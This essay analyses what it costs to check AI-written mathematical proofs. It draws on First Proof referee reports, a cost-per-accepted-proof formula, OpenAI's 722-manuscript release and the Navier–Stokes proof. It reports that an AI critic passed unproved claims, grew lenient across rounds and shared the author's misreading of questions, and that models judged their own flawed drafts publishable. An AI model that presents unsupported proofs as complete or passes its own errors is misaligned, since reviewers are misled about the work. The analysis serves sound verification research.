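The first is routine, because *n*² + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1) is the product of two consecutive numbers, one of which must be even. The second is false, but a reader who tests small cases will find that it holds for every *n* from 1 to 39. It first fails at *n* = 40, which gives 1,681 = 41 × 41. The third is Goldbach's conjecture from 1742, which mathematicians were still trying to prove more than 250 years later.

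Each claim fits on one line, but a reader who doesn't recognise the claims can only tell them apart by trying to prove them. If a day's attempt fails, the claim may be false, or its proof may take another day or another century.

Checking an informal proof includes both reading what the author wrote and supplying what the author left out. The argument from P and NP covers only the reading. The number of pages limits the time spent reading but not the time spent filling gaps, because a single missing argument could be longer than the rest of the paper.

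In practice, specialists recognise many claims and can guess how hard others would be to prove. The June round of First Proof shows how much this helps them check proofs.

### Three gaps from the June test

Problem 8 concerned matroids, which generalise linear independence. A valuated matroid also attaches a number to each maximal independent set, subject to certain conditions, and a flag is a nested chain of valuated matroids. In solution 8A, ProofCouncil wrote down a family of valuated matroids and asserted that it was a flag, citing two sources. One proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, the "fact" isn't in the literature.

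The referees spent a lot of time trying to work out how to prove the claim. They came up with some ideas and concluded that it was probably true, but agreed that a proof would take substantial work. They debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions, and the editors rejected it. The people who set the problem had foreseen the difficulty, giving an advanced AI system a 60–70% chance of finding the right construction but only a 40–50% chance of verifying clearly and correctly that it works.

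In solution 3C, ChatGPT left out something that may be much harder to prove. Problem 3 concerns several independent coins that each land heads with probability *p* and have weights that add up to 1. It asks for which *p* the total weight of the heads is at least *p* with probability at least *p*, whatever the weights. For example, *p* = 0.4 fails because with three equally weighted coins, the total reaches 0.4 only if at least two land heads, which happens with probability 0.352.

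ChatGPT's first lemma compares coins of unequal weight with coins of equal weight, which are much easier to analyse. Its second lemma deals with the equal case. The rest of the argument is straightforward and appears to be correct, so the proof depends on these two lemmas, neither of which is in the cited sources. The referees recognised Csóka's open conjecture behind the first lemma, which becomes a form of that conjecture if its strict inequality is replaced with a non-strict one. Csóka's conjecture is probably at least as hard as the decades-old conjecture that the problem setters had linked to their question.

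A referee who knows this can stop at once, but one who has never heard of Csóka's conjecture might spend weeks on the lemma. If they failed to prove it, the editors still wouldn't know whether it was true. UCLA's solution to the same problem, 3B, also relied on a comparison lemma missing from its sources, and the referees found an explicit counterexample to that lemma.

In 10A, ProofCouncil had the right approach but executed it badly. Problem 10 asks for a proof that certain algebras, built from smaller ones according to a network, have a property called proper proximality. One referee found that ProofCouncil had left out part of a definition and hadn't justified its computations. Another estimated that an expert would need "anywhere from 2 days to perhaps a week" to rewrite the solution and fix everything.

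That repair would cost between $720 and $1,800 at eight hours a day and $45 an hour, the wage from *Scientific sinkhole*. ProofCouncil's attempt cost $673. The problem's author thought a strong graduate student would need two or three weeks to prove the result and write it up, so the repair would take between about an eighth and half as long as a new proof. The true fraction is probably higher, because an expert would presumably also write a new proof faster than a student would.

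### When a missing step counts as a gap

First Proof distinguishes minor revisions from major ones by whether anyone would need to review the correction. This test also works as a definition of a gap, which is a missing argument whose replacement would need checking. The replacement may have gaps of its own. By this test, 8A and 10A clearly have gaps, and so does 3C.

Referees have to apply the test before anyone has written the correction, so the result depends on their confidence. Scientific American calls the threshold "somewhat murky" and reports that some answers fell on its edge. A referee found one step in UCLA's solution to problem 2 unclear, but further analysis showed that it follows immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks. The step was not a gap, but someone had to find the formula to be sure.

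In its instructions for checkers, *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) defines a critical gap as a step that the rest of the proof depends on and that a competent reader can't fill in by standard methods. Errors in side remarks and skipped routine algebra don't count, but an induction without its base case does, and so does "by symmetry" where the symmetry doesn't hold. For instance, an author may assume that *a* is the smaller of two numbers *a* and *b* if the theorem treats them alike, but otherwise the assumption leaves out half the cases. The wording is the same either way, so the reader has to go back to the theorem to check.

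An AI judge described in *SnapJudge* (2026), a system for detecting AI-written mathematical text, grades defects by what it would take to repair them. The scale runs from gaps a careful reader can fill in one line to proofs nobody can repair because the statement is false. The judge's instructions assume that every published proof has compressed steps, and they require it to support each grade with something checkable. That requirement is sensible, but it means measuring a gap takes some of the same work as filling it.

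### Why reading a sample fails

A reader without time for a full check could check some of the steps and trust the rest, but this wouldn't establish that the proof is correct, because even one bad step in 200 invalidates it. Manufacturers can test a sample of their products because they want to know roughly what share is defective.

Suppose a proof has *n* steps and exactly one of them is fatally wrong. A reader who checks *m* randomly chosen steps will find the bad one with probability *m*/*n*. Checking 20 steps out of 200 therefore finds the error 10% of the time. To find it with 95% probability, the reader has to check 95% of the proof, which for a 12-page solution means all but about half a page.

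Finding no errors in a sample of steps is also weak evidence that the whole proof is right. If half of all submitted proofs are correct, as half of ChatGPT's were in June, and each incorrect proof has one fatal step, then a proof still has a one-in-three chance of being wrong after a reader checks half its steps and finds no errors.

Sampling works better on bad proofs with many independent errors. If ten steps are fatally wrong, checking about a quarter of the proof finds at least one of them 95% of the time. If only three are, the reader has to check about 63% of the proof for the same chance. If AI systems improve by making fewer errors per proof, sampling will become less useful, because wrong proofs will contain fewer bad steps.

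These figures also assume that a reader who looks at the bad step will recognise it as bad. If the step is an unproved claim like the one in 8A, looking at it isn't enough. A reader who recognises a fatal step only 90% of the time can't reach 95% even by reading everything.

Referees check the hardest steps rather than choosing at random, and AI proofs often have their gaps in those steps. This makes referees much more likely to find an error, but it doesn't help with a mistake in a tedious calculation that a reader would naturally skip.

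### Proofs designed for sampling

Computer scientists have found a way to write proofs so that they can be checked by sampling. In the early 1990s, a group that included Sanjeev Arora, who later co-developed Princeton's Momus, proved the PCP theorem, short for "probabilistically checkable proofs". It shows that any formal proof can be rewritten in a longer form that a reader can test by looking at a small, fixed number of randomly chosen symbols. If the theorem being proved has a valid proof of the stated length, the properly rewritten version always passes. If it has none, any purported proof will fail the test at least half the time.

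The number of symbols to check doesn't grow with the length of the proof. If the test is repeated five times, a false claim passes with probability at most 1/32, or about 3%. Checking a handful of symbols therefore gives more than 95% assurance, whereas a reader of an ordinary proof would have to check 95% of the steps.

Asking about many lines at once makes an error easier to detect. Suppose one of 200 lines is wrong. Checking a single random line exposes the error with probability 1/200. If we instead toss a coin for each line to decide whether to select it, then ask whether the selection contains an odd number of wrong lines, the answer is "odd" with probability 1/2, because half of all possible selections include the wrong line. The probability would still be exactly 1/2 if two lines were wrong, or fifty.

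Answering the question would normally mean reading about a hundred lines. In one of the simplest constructions, the author instead encodes the proof in an enormous table with a great deal of repetition, and the reader can work out the answer from a few entries. Further random tests catch inconsistencies in the table. More elaborate constructions keep the table manageable. In all these constructions, an error in one line of the original proof affects a large share of the possible tests.

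Ordinary prose has no such redundancy. The fatal error in solution 5C was a dropped "almost". Correcting it would change a word or two and leave the surrounding pages as they were, so a reader who sampled only those pages would see nothing unusual. Some mathematical errors do spread, since a false lemma often has false consequences that a specialist can test. But a wrong step need not have consequences in the passages a reader checks.

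No one can simply convert a prose proof into the PCP form either. The method needs a fixed rule for deciding whether each line is right, and no such rule applies to "this follows by standard arguments". Someone would first have to fill the gaps by writing out the missing inferences. By then the proof would be formal and Lean could check every line, so sampling would save only computer time. Another way to avoid reading the whole proof is debate, in which AI systems argue over it to direct the reader to its flawed step.

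### Rejecting at the gap

The author has the burden of proof, so a checker who reaches an unsupported step can reject the proof without finding out whether the step is true. The length of the text then once again limits the work of checking. A referee of 8A could have looked up the two citations, seen that neither supported the claim, and stopped.

When there are too many bad proofs, readers may have no choice but to leave them unrepaired. Daniel Litt told Scientific American that in First Proof's February round, the models produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Nobody could try to repair all of that. In First Proof's October scoring, a wrong proof could score below no answer. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, observes that this makes the burden of reading an incorrect proof part of the evaluation.

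Some of the referees' work in June came from the grading scheme. A solution deserved rejection if its strategy was "not clearly salvageable", and major revisions if the strategy was sound but needed significant work. To choose between these grades, the referees of 8A had to judge whether anyone could prove the missing claim. Under a pass-or-fail rule, they would not have needed to, since the solution would have failed either way.

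But the checker still has to decide which missing steps justify a rejection. All informal proofs omit steps, so a checker who rejected a proof for any omission would reject them all. A checker who rejects only for gaps has to tell them from routine omissions, which can take time too. A strict reader might have rejected UCLA's correct solution to problem 2 at the unclear step. ChatGPT's solution to problem 6 passed as essentially flawless, and one of its referees wrote that the reader could justify every claim with "a bit of looking back in the text". A checker unwilling to look back would have rejected it.

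A strict rule also rejects proofs that people could repair. It would reject ProofCouncil's solution to problem 10 and UCLA's solution to problem 8, which contained ideas that an expert could develop into a complete proof. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had a gap serious enough to justify rejection, and he and Richard Taylor needed about a year to work around it.

OpenAI's October release gives some idea of how common repairable proofs are. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count three withdrawn proofs and 14 others that needed repairs by October 10, four days after publication. A reader who rejected all 17 at the first fault would have discarded 14 that OpenAI did not withdraw. Some of these repairs may have been minor revisions, and the proportion may change because readers could hardly have checked everything in four days. thezvi (2026),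 in *New Math from OpenAI*, adds that all three withdrawn manuscripts came from the group without Lean proofs.

A referee who rejects a human author's proof because of a gap can ask the author for the missing argument. The person who submits an AI proof may not understand the question. They can pass it to the AI system, which will probably answer within the hour for a few dollars, but then the referee must check the new text. If the system replaces one unsupported claim with another, the referee can reject that too, but each round takes expert time.

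Whether a quick rejection is enough depends on what the reader wants. A journal editor only has to decide whether to publish, and can leave the gap to the author. Someone who needs to know whether the theorem is true learns almost nothing from a rejection, because a true theorem can have a bad proof. The referees of 8A at least knew from the human solution that the answer to problem 8 was yes. If the problem had been open, they would have had a lemma they believed but couldn't prove, and no answer to the original question.

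## The cost of each accepted proof, and of a whole batch

Getting a correct proof from an AI system takes time to check that proof and also time to read the failed attempts before it. If the system is usually wrong, the failures can take up most of the total time.

### Adding up the bill

Suppose an AI system produces a large number of proofs. A reader screens each one quickly, and referees fully check those that pass. The total cost depends on six quantities:

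- *g* is the cost of generating one proof.
- *t* is the cost of screening one proof.
- *c* is the cost of fully checking one proof.
- *p* is the success rate, the share of submitted proofs that are correct.
- *s* is the share of correct proofs that pass the screening.
- *f* is the share of wrong proofs that pass the screening.

Imagine 1,000 proofs, of which 100 are correct. If 95% of the correct proofs and 20% of the wrong ones pass the screening, the referees receive 95 correct proofs and 180 wrong ones. Generation and screening cost 1,000 × (*g* + *t*), the full checks cost 275 × *c*, and the whole sum buys 95 accepted proofs. In general:

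> cost per accepted proof = [*g* + *t* + (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)*c*] / (*ps*)

The expression in square brackets is the average spending on each submitted proof, and *ps* is the share of submissions that referees accept. The formula assumes that referees doing full checks accept every correct proof and reject every wrong one, and that a wrong proof takes as long to check as a correct one.

The table below gives the cost in referee-days and omits *g*. It uses *c* = 1.5 referee-days, from First Proof's June round, and compares a success rate of 10% with that round's rate of 17 out of 39. The screening figures are only illustrative and assume *t* = 0.1 referee-days, or 48 minutes.

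| Screening | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 17/39 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 3.4 |
| Good (*s* = 0.95, *f* = 0.2) | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| Failed (*s* = 0.95, *f* = 0.9) | 15.3 | 3.6 |

When 10% of proofs are correct, referees without screening check ten proofs for every correct one, which takes 15 days. Good screening saves almost two-thirds of that time. But if 90% of the wrong proofs get through, screening takes more time than it saves. Screening matters less when 17 out of 39 proofs are correct, because referees then check only about 1.3 wrong proofs for each correct one.

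If generation is free, screening saves time only when *t* is smaller than (1 − *p*)(*s* − *f*)*c*. With the other figures from the table, *f* has to be below 0.88 at a success rate of 10%, and below 0.28 at 90%, the rate ProofCouncil reached in October. Quick screening becomes less useful as AI systems improve because there are fewer wrong proofs to catch.

The faults that referees found in June give a rough idea of what real screening might achieve. Rejecting every solution with a wrong citation or one of the more visible faults would have removed 20 of the 22 failures and three of the 17 correct solutions, so *s* is about 0.82 and *f* about 0.09. Looking for these faults would have saved a reader time if it took less than five hours per solution. That is long enough to open the paper behind the hardest step, but perhaps not to look up every reference.

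The formula's assumptions matter most when the success rate is low. Referees can often stop at the first fatal error, so wrong proofs take less time to check. If checking a wrong proof takes half as long as checking a correct one, the 15 days fall to about eight. Referees also make mistakes. If they accept 5% of the wrong proofs they check, then without screening they would accept 100 correct proofs and 45 wrong ones out of 1,000, so almost a third of the accepted proofs would be wrong. Good screening would cut that share to about 9%, provided that referees catch the errors that screening missed at least as often as they catch other errors.

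### What First Proof's systems cost per correct answer

The next table applies the same calculation to individual systems, using each system's own bill and success rate and valuing a referee-day at $360 (eight hours at $45 an hour). It divides the referees' time in each round equally among the solutions, which probably favours systems whose proofs are hard to read.

| System and round | Passed | Referee-days per accepted proof | Total cost per accepted proof |
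|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, June | 5 of 10 | 3.1 | $1,130 |
| ProofCouncil, June | 6 of 9 | 2.3 | $1,360 |
| Moonshot, June | 5 of 10 | 3.1 | $2,070 |
| Momus, June | 1 of 10 | 15.4 | $6,550 |
| GPT-6 Astra, October | 7 of 10 | 1.9 | $690 |
| ProofCouncil, October | 9 of 10 | 1.5 | $740 |

Momus's solutions cost much less to generate than ProofCouncil's, but its one accepted proof was by far the most expensive because the referees had to read ten solutions to find it. Humanize, the open-weight system in the October round, solved no problems, so at that rate no amount of money or reading time would have produced a correct proof.

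For ChatGPT and Astra, computing makes up only about 1 or 2% of the total cost, so cheaper computing would save almost nothing. A higher rate of correct answers would save a lot. ProofCouncil's computing costs more, but it needs less of the referees' time per accepted proof. With that time valued at $45 an hour, Astra was slightly cheaper overall in October. ProofCouncil was cheaper if a specialist's time is worth more than about $60 an hour.

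### When checking beats proving it yourself

Checking AI proofs is worthwhile for a mathematician if the cost per accepted proof is lower than the effort of proving the result without AI. If there is no screening and generation costs are close to zero, *p* must be greater than *c* divided by that effort.

Problem 5 in the June round took its authors four to five weeks, or 20 to 25 working days. At an average of 1.5 referee-days per check, AI proofs would save time on a problem like this if at least 6 to 8% of them were correct. Problem 4 took about two weeks at a third of the author's working time, or 3.3 days, so the success rate would have to be at least 45%. For problem 7, three people spent three to four hours each, at most 1.5 days in total, so even an AI system that was always right would save them time only if its proofs took less time to check than average.

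These thresholds are hard to use in advance because nobody knows the success rate for a particular problem. The rate also tends to be lower on problems where help would be most valuable. All four systems solved problem 7, only one solved problem 5, and none solved problem 4. An average success rate over a whole test therefore overstates what a reader can expect on a hard problem.

The comparison also assumes that someone would otherwise have spent the effort to prove the result by hand. Some questions in OpenAI's October release were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians suspected they had been generated by the model rather than by anyone at the company, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If nobody wanted the answer to a question, three days spent checking the proof are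 wasted, even if a human would have needed three years to write one.

The person who submits a proof usually pays only to generate it. If that costs $3.60 and a correct proof would bring some credit, submitting one may be worthwhile even with a 1% chance of success. At that rate, referees would need 150 days for each correct proof, or about 43 with good screening. Every submitter can therefore benefit even when the total effort of checking far outweighs its value.

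### More claims than readers

El Louadi and Maher Kallel compare the rates at which claims are produced and audited, instead of the cost of one proof. A company can produce claims no faster than its budget divided by *g*. Specialists can audit them no faster than their available reading hours divided by the hours each audit takes. AI drives *g* towards zero but doesn't shorten audits or create more specialists, so unaudited claims accumulate.

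Their argument concerns theorems with Lean proofs, where people have to audit only the formal statement. For an informal proof, someone has to check the whole argument, so the second rate is probably lower still. Suppose a field has 20 specialists and each spends one working day a month checking AI proofs. At 1.5 days per proof, they can check 13 a month, however many are produced. At ChatGPT's June price of about $12 per proof, a company with a monthly budget of $10,000 can produce more than 800 a month. At Astra's October price of $3.60, it can produce almost 2,800.

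Better screening or a higher success rate does help, since both raise the number of correct proofs that come out of the same 20 days:

| Correct proofs a month from 20 referee-days | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 17/39 |
|---|---|---|
| No screening | 1.3 | 5.8 |
| Good screening | 3.7 | 9.3 |

The supply of reading time can also grow somewhat. First Proof brought 30 specialists together twice, and OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops on its results. El Louadi and Kallel argue that the people who can audit a claim would otherwise be proving theorems, so extra hours of checking leave them less time for their own research. They assume the supply is fixed for the next few years, but accept that more mathematicians are learning to read formal proofs.

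A growing backlog is a problem only if specialists can't find and check the results they need. Nobody has to check a proof of something nobody cares about, and readers lose only the time it takes to skip the manuscript. El Louadi and Kallel worry that claims with Lean certificates are hard to dismiss and, in large numbers, hard to prioritise. Informal proofs are easier to dismiss, but readers who dismiss them may miss correct ones.

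### OpenAI's October release

OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 is the largest test of this argument so far. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes 722 preprints on 372 problems. There are fewer separate results than manuscripts because, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

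If each family solves one of those problems, OpenAI published solutions to about 9% of them. This is not quite the formula's success rate, because some of the published proofs may be wrong and the model may have solved more problems than OpenAI published. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company released the results it judged significant enough. The published figures also don't show how often the model admitted failure or returned a wrong proof. thezvi quotes an instruction in the prompt to present a full solution even if the problem was open, which may have encouraged wrong proofs.

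People or software had to separate the results worth publishing from the rest. Checking one proof for each of the 4,000 problems, at 1.5 days per proof, would have taken outside referees 6,000 days, or about 27 years of one person's work. OpenAI spared them most of this, but the average of three hours of computing doesn't show how much work the sorting took.

OpenAI's published manuscripts number 719 after three withdrawals. Reading them all at 1.5 days each would take nearly 1,080 referee-days, or almost five years for one person, and cost about $390,000 in wages. Leaving out all secondary manuscripts and the roughly 42% of main results that have a Lean version would reduce this to roughly 320 days. Both estimates are probably too low, because First Proof's solutions had at most 12 pages and its referees could compare them with a human proof.

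Readers first have to find the relevant manuscripts. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the 40-page list of abstracts overwhelming, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and considered only seven relevant. If that proportion held for the whole release, mathematicians would want to check about 170 manuscripts, which would take some 250 referee-days. One person's opinion of 30 papers is weak evidence about the other 689, but it suggests that mathematicians would want to check far fewer proofs than the release contains.

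Poor writing may make readers throw out correct proofs too. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American that some of the texts were AI garbage and that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. The mathematician Melissa Lee writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible and, as an editor, would have put it "straight into the bin". Neither Bauerschmidt nor the colleague claimed that the proofs were wrong. If most of the proofs are correct, rejecting the ones that are hard to read discards many correct proofs and catches few errors.

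### What readers have found so far

Besides withdrawing three manuscripts, OpenAI revised 14 others within days, repairing proofs, correcting claims, clarifying hypotheses and updating a citation. Infobae relays a report that some of the original errors had invalidated the papers' conclusions.

These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but we can't calculate its error rate without knowing how many manuscripts people checked, and nobody appears to have published that count. The rate would be very low if they had read all 722 carefully, and 34% if they had read only 50. Infobae's report of November 29, almost eight weeks after the release, still mentions three withdrawals and the same share of main results with a Lean version. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable, and some to contain errors that may be serious.

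Proofs in one batch can also fail together, as the three withdrawn ones did because of a single sign error. A referee who starts with the manuscript the others rely on can reject all three after one check, which would take 1.5 days instead of 4.5. If the argument had been correct, the other two would still have needed checking. The average time needed to check a batch therefore depends partly on whether authors say which results rely on which.

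Sources disagree about whose checking led to the withdrawals. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI discovered the problems in an internal audit, whereas Infobae credits outside experts. If OpenAI found them, it could have done so before publication. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks the company should have announced the results with Lean proofs first.

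OpenAI consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence about the release. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the group doesn't regard its involvement as validation of the results and leaves their analysis to mathematicians.

### What cheap generation leaves out

First Proof's June bill and Wang's estimate for the AdaBoost proof both come to roughly $20 an hour. At that rate, three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking cost about $60, if OpenAI's unreleased model costs as much to run as the public ones. On the same assumption, the published results cost between $22,000 and $43,000, depending on whether OpenAI counts families or manuscripts as "results". Reading the manuscripts would cost at least nine times as much.

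Including the failed attempts changes this comparison considerably. If the model spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems, it used 12,000 hours, worth about $240,000. That comes to $645 for each published family instead of $60, and reading the release would cost only about 1.6 times as much as generating it. The true ratio could be higher or lower, because the model may have stopped early on problems it couldn't solve, or spent much longer on them than on the others.

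OpenAI could settle this by publishing its logs. The advisory group had asked AI companies to disclose prompts and computing times, but Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI released neither the prompts nor the computing time for each problem. The company told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt. Sutherland would treat that claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve.

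The cost of OpenAI's ten August results is even less certain. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) understood OpenAI to have spent less than $2,000 on each result, and El Louadi and Kallel also read the figure as a cost per problem. But thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a sentence from OpenAI that appears to give roughly $2,000 as the total for all ten, or $200 each. Willison adds that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it tried and failed to solve.

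El Louadi and Kallel want companies to report how many problems they attempted and abandoned, how they chose the published results, and what they spent in total. They also ask for the human hours that went into formalising the proofs and reviewing the statements. For the October release, OpenAI gave the approximate number of problems, which is more than it did in August. Outsiders still need most of the other figures to calculate the cost per accepted proof.

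### The Navier–Stokes bill

OpenAI's most famous result was far more expensive. On September 1, the company heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, which carry $1 million prizes each. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), OpenAI then ran its model on all the open Millennium problems and a few other major problems. A week later, it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

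The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs* reports that the effort used about 10,000 AI agents over 88 hours. Formalising and verifying the proof took another 17 hours, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. OpenAI says it spent millions of dollars on computing for the Millennium problems, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on Navier–Stokes themselves, alleged that the company had used their data and ideas and then spent about $15 million on computing. OpenAI denies the allegations.

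The $15 million is at least plausible. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, that is 880,000 agent-hours at about $17 each, close to the rate for ChatGPT Pro. But some agents may have been idle much of the time, and an agent may use more or less computing than ChatGPT Pro. The cost should also include the attempts on the other problems, successful or not, since OpenAI couldn't have known in advance which one its model would solve.

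This proof almost certainly cost more to generate than it will cost to check. It is 166 pages long, so a check at the pace of First Proof's June referees would take about 21 days and cost roughly $7,500. That pace is surely too fast for such a difficult text. But even an extreme version of the Kepler panel, with 12 specialists working full-time for four years at $45 an hour, would cost about $3.8 million in wages, a quarter of the alleged computing bill.

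The check is not over, however. NPR reports that mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct but find it very hard to read. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, has called the problem "apparently" solved, and its rules require a long deliberation.

The next proof of this kind will take even more reading. On October 26, OpenAI claimed to have solved part of another Millennium problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. At the June referees' pace, one complete reading would take more than 140 days, or nearly six working weeks for each member if they divided the pages. As long as the text stays private, nobody outside the committee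 can help check it.

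## Whether machines can take over the checking

Two kinds of program could do a referee's checking. An AI verifier reads the prose and reports errors, as a person would. A proof checker such as Lean inspects every inference of a formal proof, but a person or an AI system must first translate the prose into formal language. With either, someone still has to know what the theorem was supposed to claim.

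### An author and a critic

ProofCouncil solved more problems than any other system in both graded First Proof rounds, and it checks its own work before anyone else reads it. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that took part in June. One instance of GPT-5.5 Pro, the author, writes a proof, a bibliography and notes on ideas that failed. A second instance, the critic, reads all three and lists gaps and errors. The author then revises the proof and the critic reads it again. Between rounds of criticism, the author can put questions to a council of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, or ask a coding agent to test a claim. In several cases, the coding agent found a counterexample to a claim in the draft.

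The critic normally has access to earlier rounds, so it can check whether the author has fixed the faults it pointed out. This access also seems to make it lenient. On problem 10, it accepted seven versions of the proof. Fresh critics, which hadn't seen the earlier discussion, rejected all seven, and the First Proof referees later decided that the proof needed major revisions. ProofCouncil starts a new critic every three rounds and counts a proof as finished only if a fresh critic accepts it too.

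The whole loop, including both writing and checking, cost about $350 per problem in June and $213 per problem on a separate set that mathematicians had sent in. At $45 an hour, that money would buy between five and eight hours of a referee's time, less than the 12 hours or so that First Proof's referees had for each solution. The loop would be good value if people could trust the critic's verdict.

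### How often AI verifiers are wrong

The referees' verdicts from June reveal mistakes by the critic. The critic accepted the solution to problem 8, which relied on a supposed fact about matroids that isn't in the literature. It also rejected every version of the solution to problem 3, although the referees passed that solution with minor revisions and no other system solved the problem.

If these were the only mistakes on the nine problems ProofCouncil answered, the critic passed one of three wrong solutions and rejected one of six correct ones. Nine solutions are far too few to establish either rate, but if both held in general and 10% of submitted proofs were correct, referees who read only the proofs the critic passed would spend about seven days per correct proof instead of 15. They would miss one correct proof in six.

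Schmitt and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 Pro to review the solution to problem 8 again. The model partly identified the weak point but asked only for minor revisions. After seeing the human proof, it asked for major revisions. Once it had also read the referees' reports, it agreed that the central claim was unproved. It apparently needed a correct proof to compare against before it could judge how much was missing, and open problems have no known proof.

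QED, the system that wrote the advection-diffusion proofs, has a better record. An expert read the 14 proofs it accepted and found them all correct. But even if one in six of the proofs QED accepts were wrong, there would still be about an 8% chance that all 14 were correct. An and Xu don't report an expert check of the 52 candidates that QED rejected, so its rate of false rejections is unknown.

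Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, study a larger set of proofs in much easier mathematics. They had Claude Opus 4.6 prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* three times, for a total of 1,395 proofs. An AI judge compared each proof with the one in Thomas Heath's classical English translation and flagged 18 as wrong. A second AI check looked for contradictions between steps that each seem sound, such as two steps that put the same point in different places. It flagged 11 proofs that the first judge had passed.

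Two of the coauthors then read all 29. They confirmed 26 errors and overturned three, all in proofs of Propositions 9.9 and 9.10. Those propositions concern square numbers, but Heath's text also covers cubes, and the judge had counted the absence of cubes as a missing case. GPT-5.5 Pro had judged the solution to problem 8 more accurately after seeing the human solution, but here the comparison with Heath's text produced the three mistaken verdicts.

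The first judge missed at least 11 of the 26 confirmed errors, so it was less reliable than the three overturned errors suggest. It may have missed more. Li and colleagues had told it to presume that a proof was valid unless it could document a specific defect. The experts read only 18 of the 371 accepted proofs that took a different route from Heath's, and none of the roughly 1,000 that followed his more closely. The AI checks later found no errors in proofs by the newer models Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. That suggests progress, but Li and colleagues report no expert review of those proofs.

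### Errors that the writer and the checker share

Running the critic several times seems an easy way to catch more errors. If each run misses the error in 20% of wrong proofs, and the runs make their mistakes independently, all three of three runs will miss it in only 0.8% of wrong proofs.

If ten out of 100 wrong proofs contain a misunderstanding that every instance of the model shares, all three critics will pass those ten, along with 0.8% of the other 90. About 11 wrong proofs then get through instead of one. A hundred critics would still pass the ten. Adding critics also increases the chance that a correct proof is rejected. If each critic independently rejects 10% of correct proofs and all three have to approve a proof, 27% of correct proofs will be rejected.

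Misreading the question is one error that an AI author and its critic can share. Besides the First Proof problems, Schmitt and colleagues tried ProofCouncil on 30 open problems from mathematicians and received 21 reviews. The reviewers judged five answers to be complete solutions and two more to be promising. None reported an error in an answer that claimed to solve the stated problem, but in two cases ProofCouncil had solved an easier problem instead. The critic read the question the same way as the author, so it was unlikely to flag the mistake.

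In *Just Type It in Isabelle!*, Kappelmann, Schäffeler and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write a mathematical paper, review its own draft, and then review it again in the role of scientific referees. These reviews found missing definitions and a misused assumption. But in both roles, the model soon judged the paper worth publishing, while human experts went on finding logical errors. Kappelmann and colleagues mention evidence that language models are worse at finding their own mistakes than those of other models. Using another company's model as the critic should therefore help, though models trained on the same papers may still misread a question in the same way.

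### Translating prose into a formal proof

A proof checker can't share the author's blind spots about logic, because it applies fixed rules to each line. This is how one might write in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem sum_even (m n : ℤ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) : Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first line states that the sum of two even integers, *m* and *n*, is even. The next two lines define *a* as half of *m* and *b* as half of *n*. The last line gives *a* + *b* as half of the sum and uses `omega`, a routine for simple equations between integers, to check the arithmetic. If an author mistakenly wrote *a* + *a* in the last line, Lean would reject the proof.

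To translate a research paper, an AI system writes the definitions and the statement, splits the proof into lemmas, and marks each missing argument with the placeholder "sorry". It then replaces the placeholders one by one, using the program's error messages to correct its mistakes. If the prose has a gap, the system has to prove the missing lemma or leave a visible "sorry". In such a translation, the claim about matroids in ProofCouncil's solution to problem 8 couldn't have passed as a known fact.

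Kappelmann and colleagues compared the cost of translating a human proof into Isabelle, a proof language similar to Lean, with that of translating an AI proof. When Isabelle prints a formula, it can omit some of the labels that show what type of object each part is. If it omits too many, it will misinterpret the formula when someone types it back in. The team wanted to prove that a particular algorithm keeps enough labels and no unnecessary ones. A human expert and an AI agent each wrote a proof in prose, and a second agent translated both.

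| | Human-written proof | AI-written proof |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the prose | About five days | $70, two hours of computing and a day of human review |
| Cost of translation | $139 | $140 |
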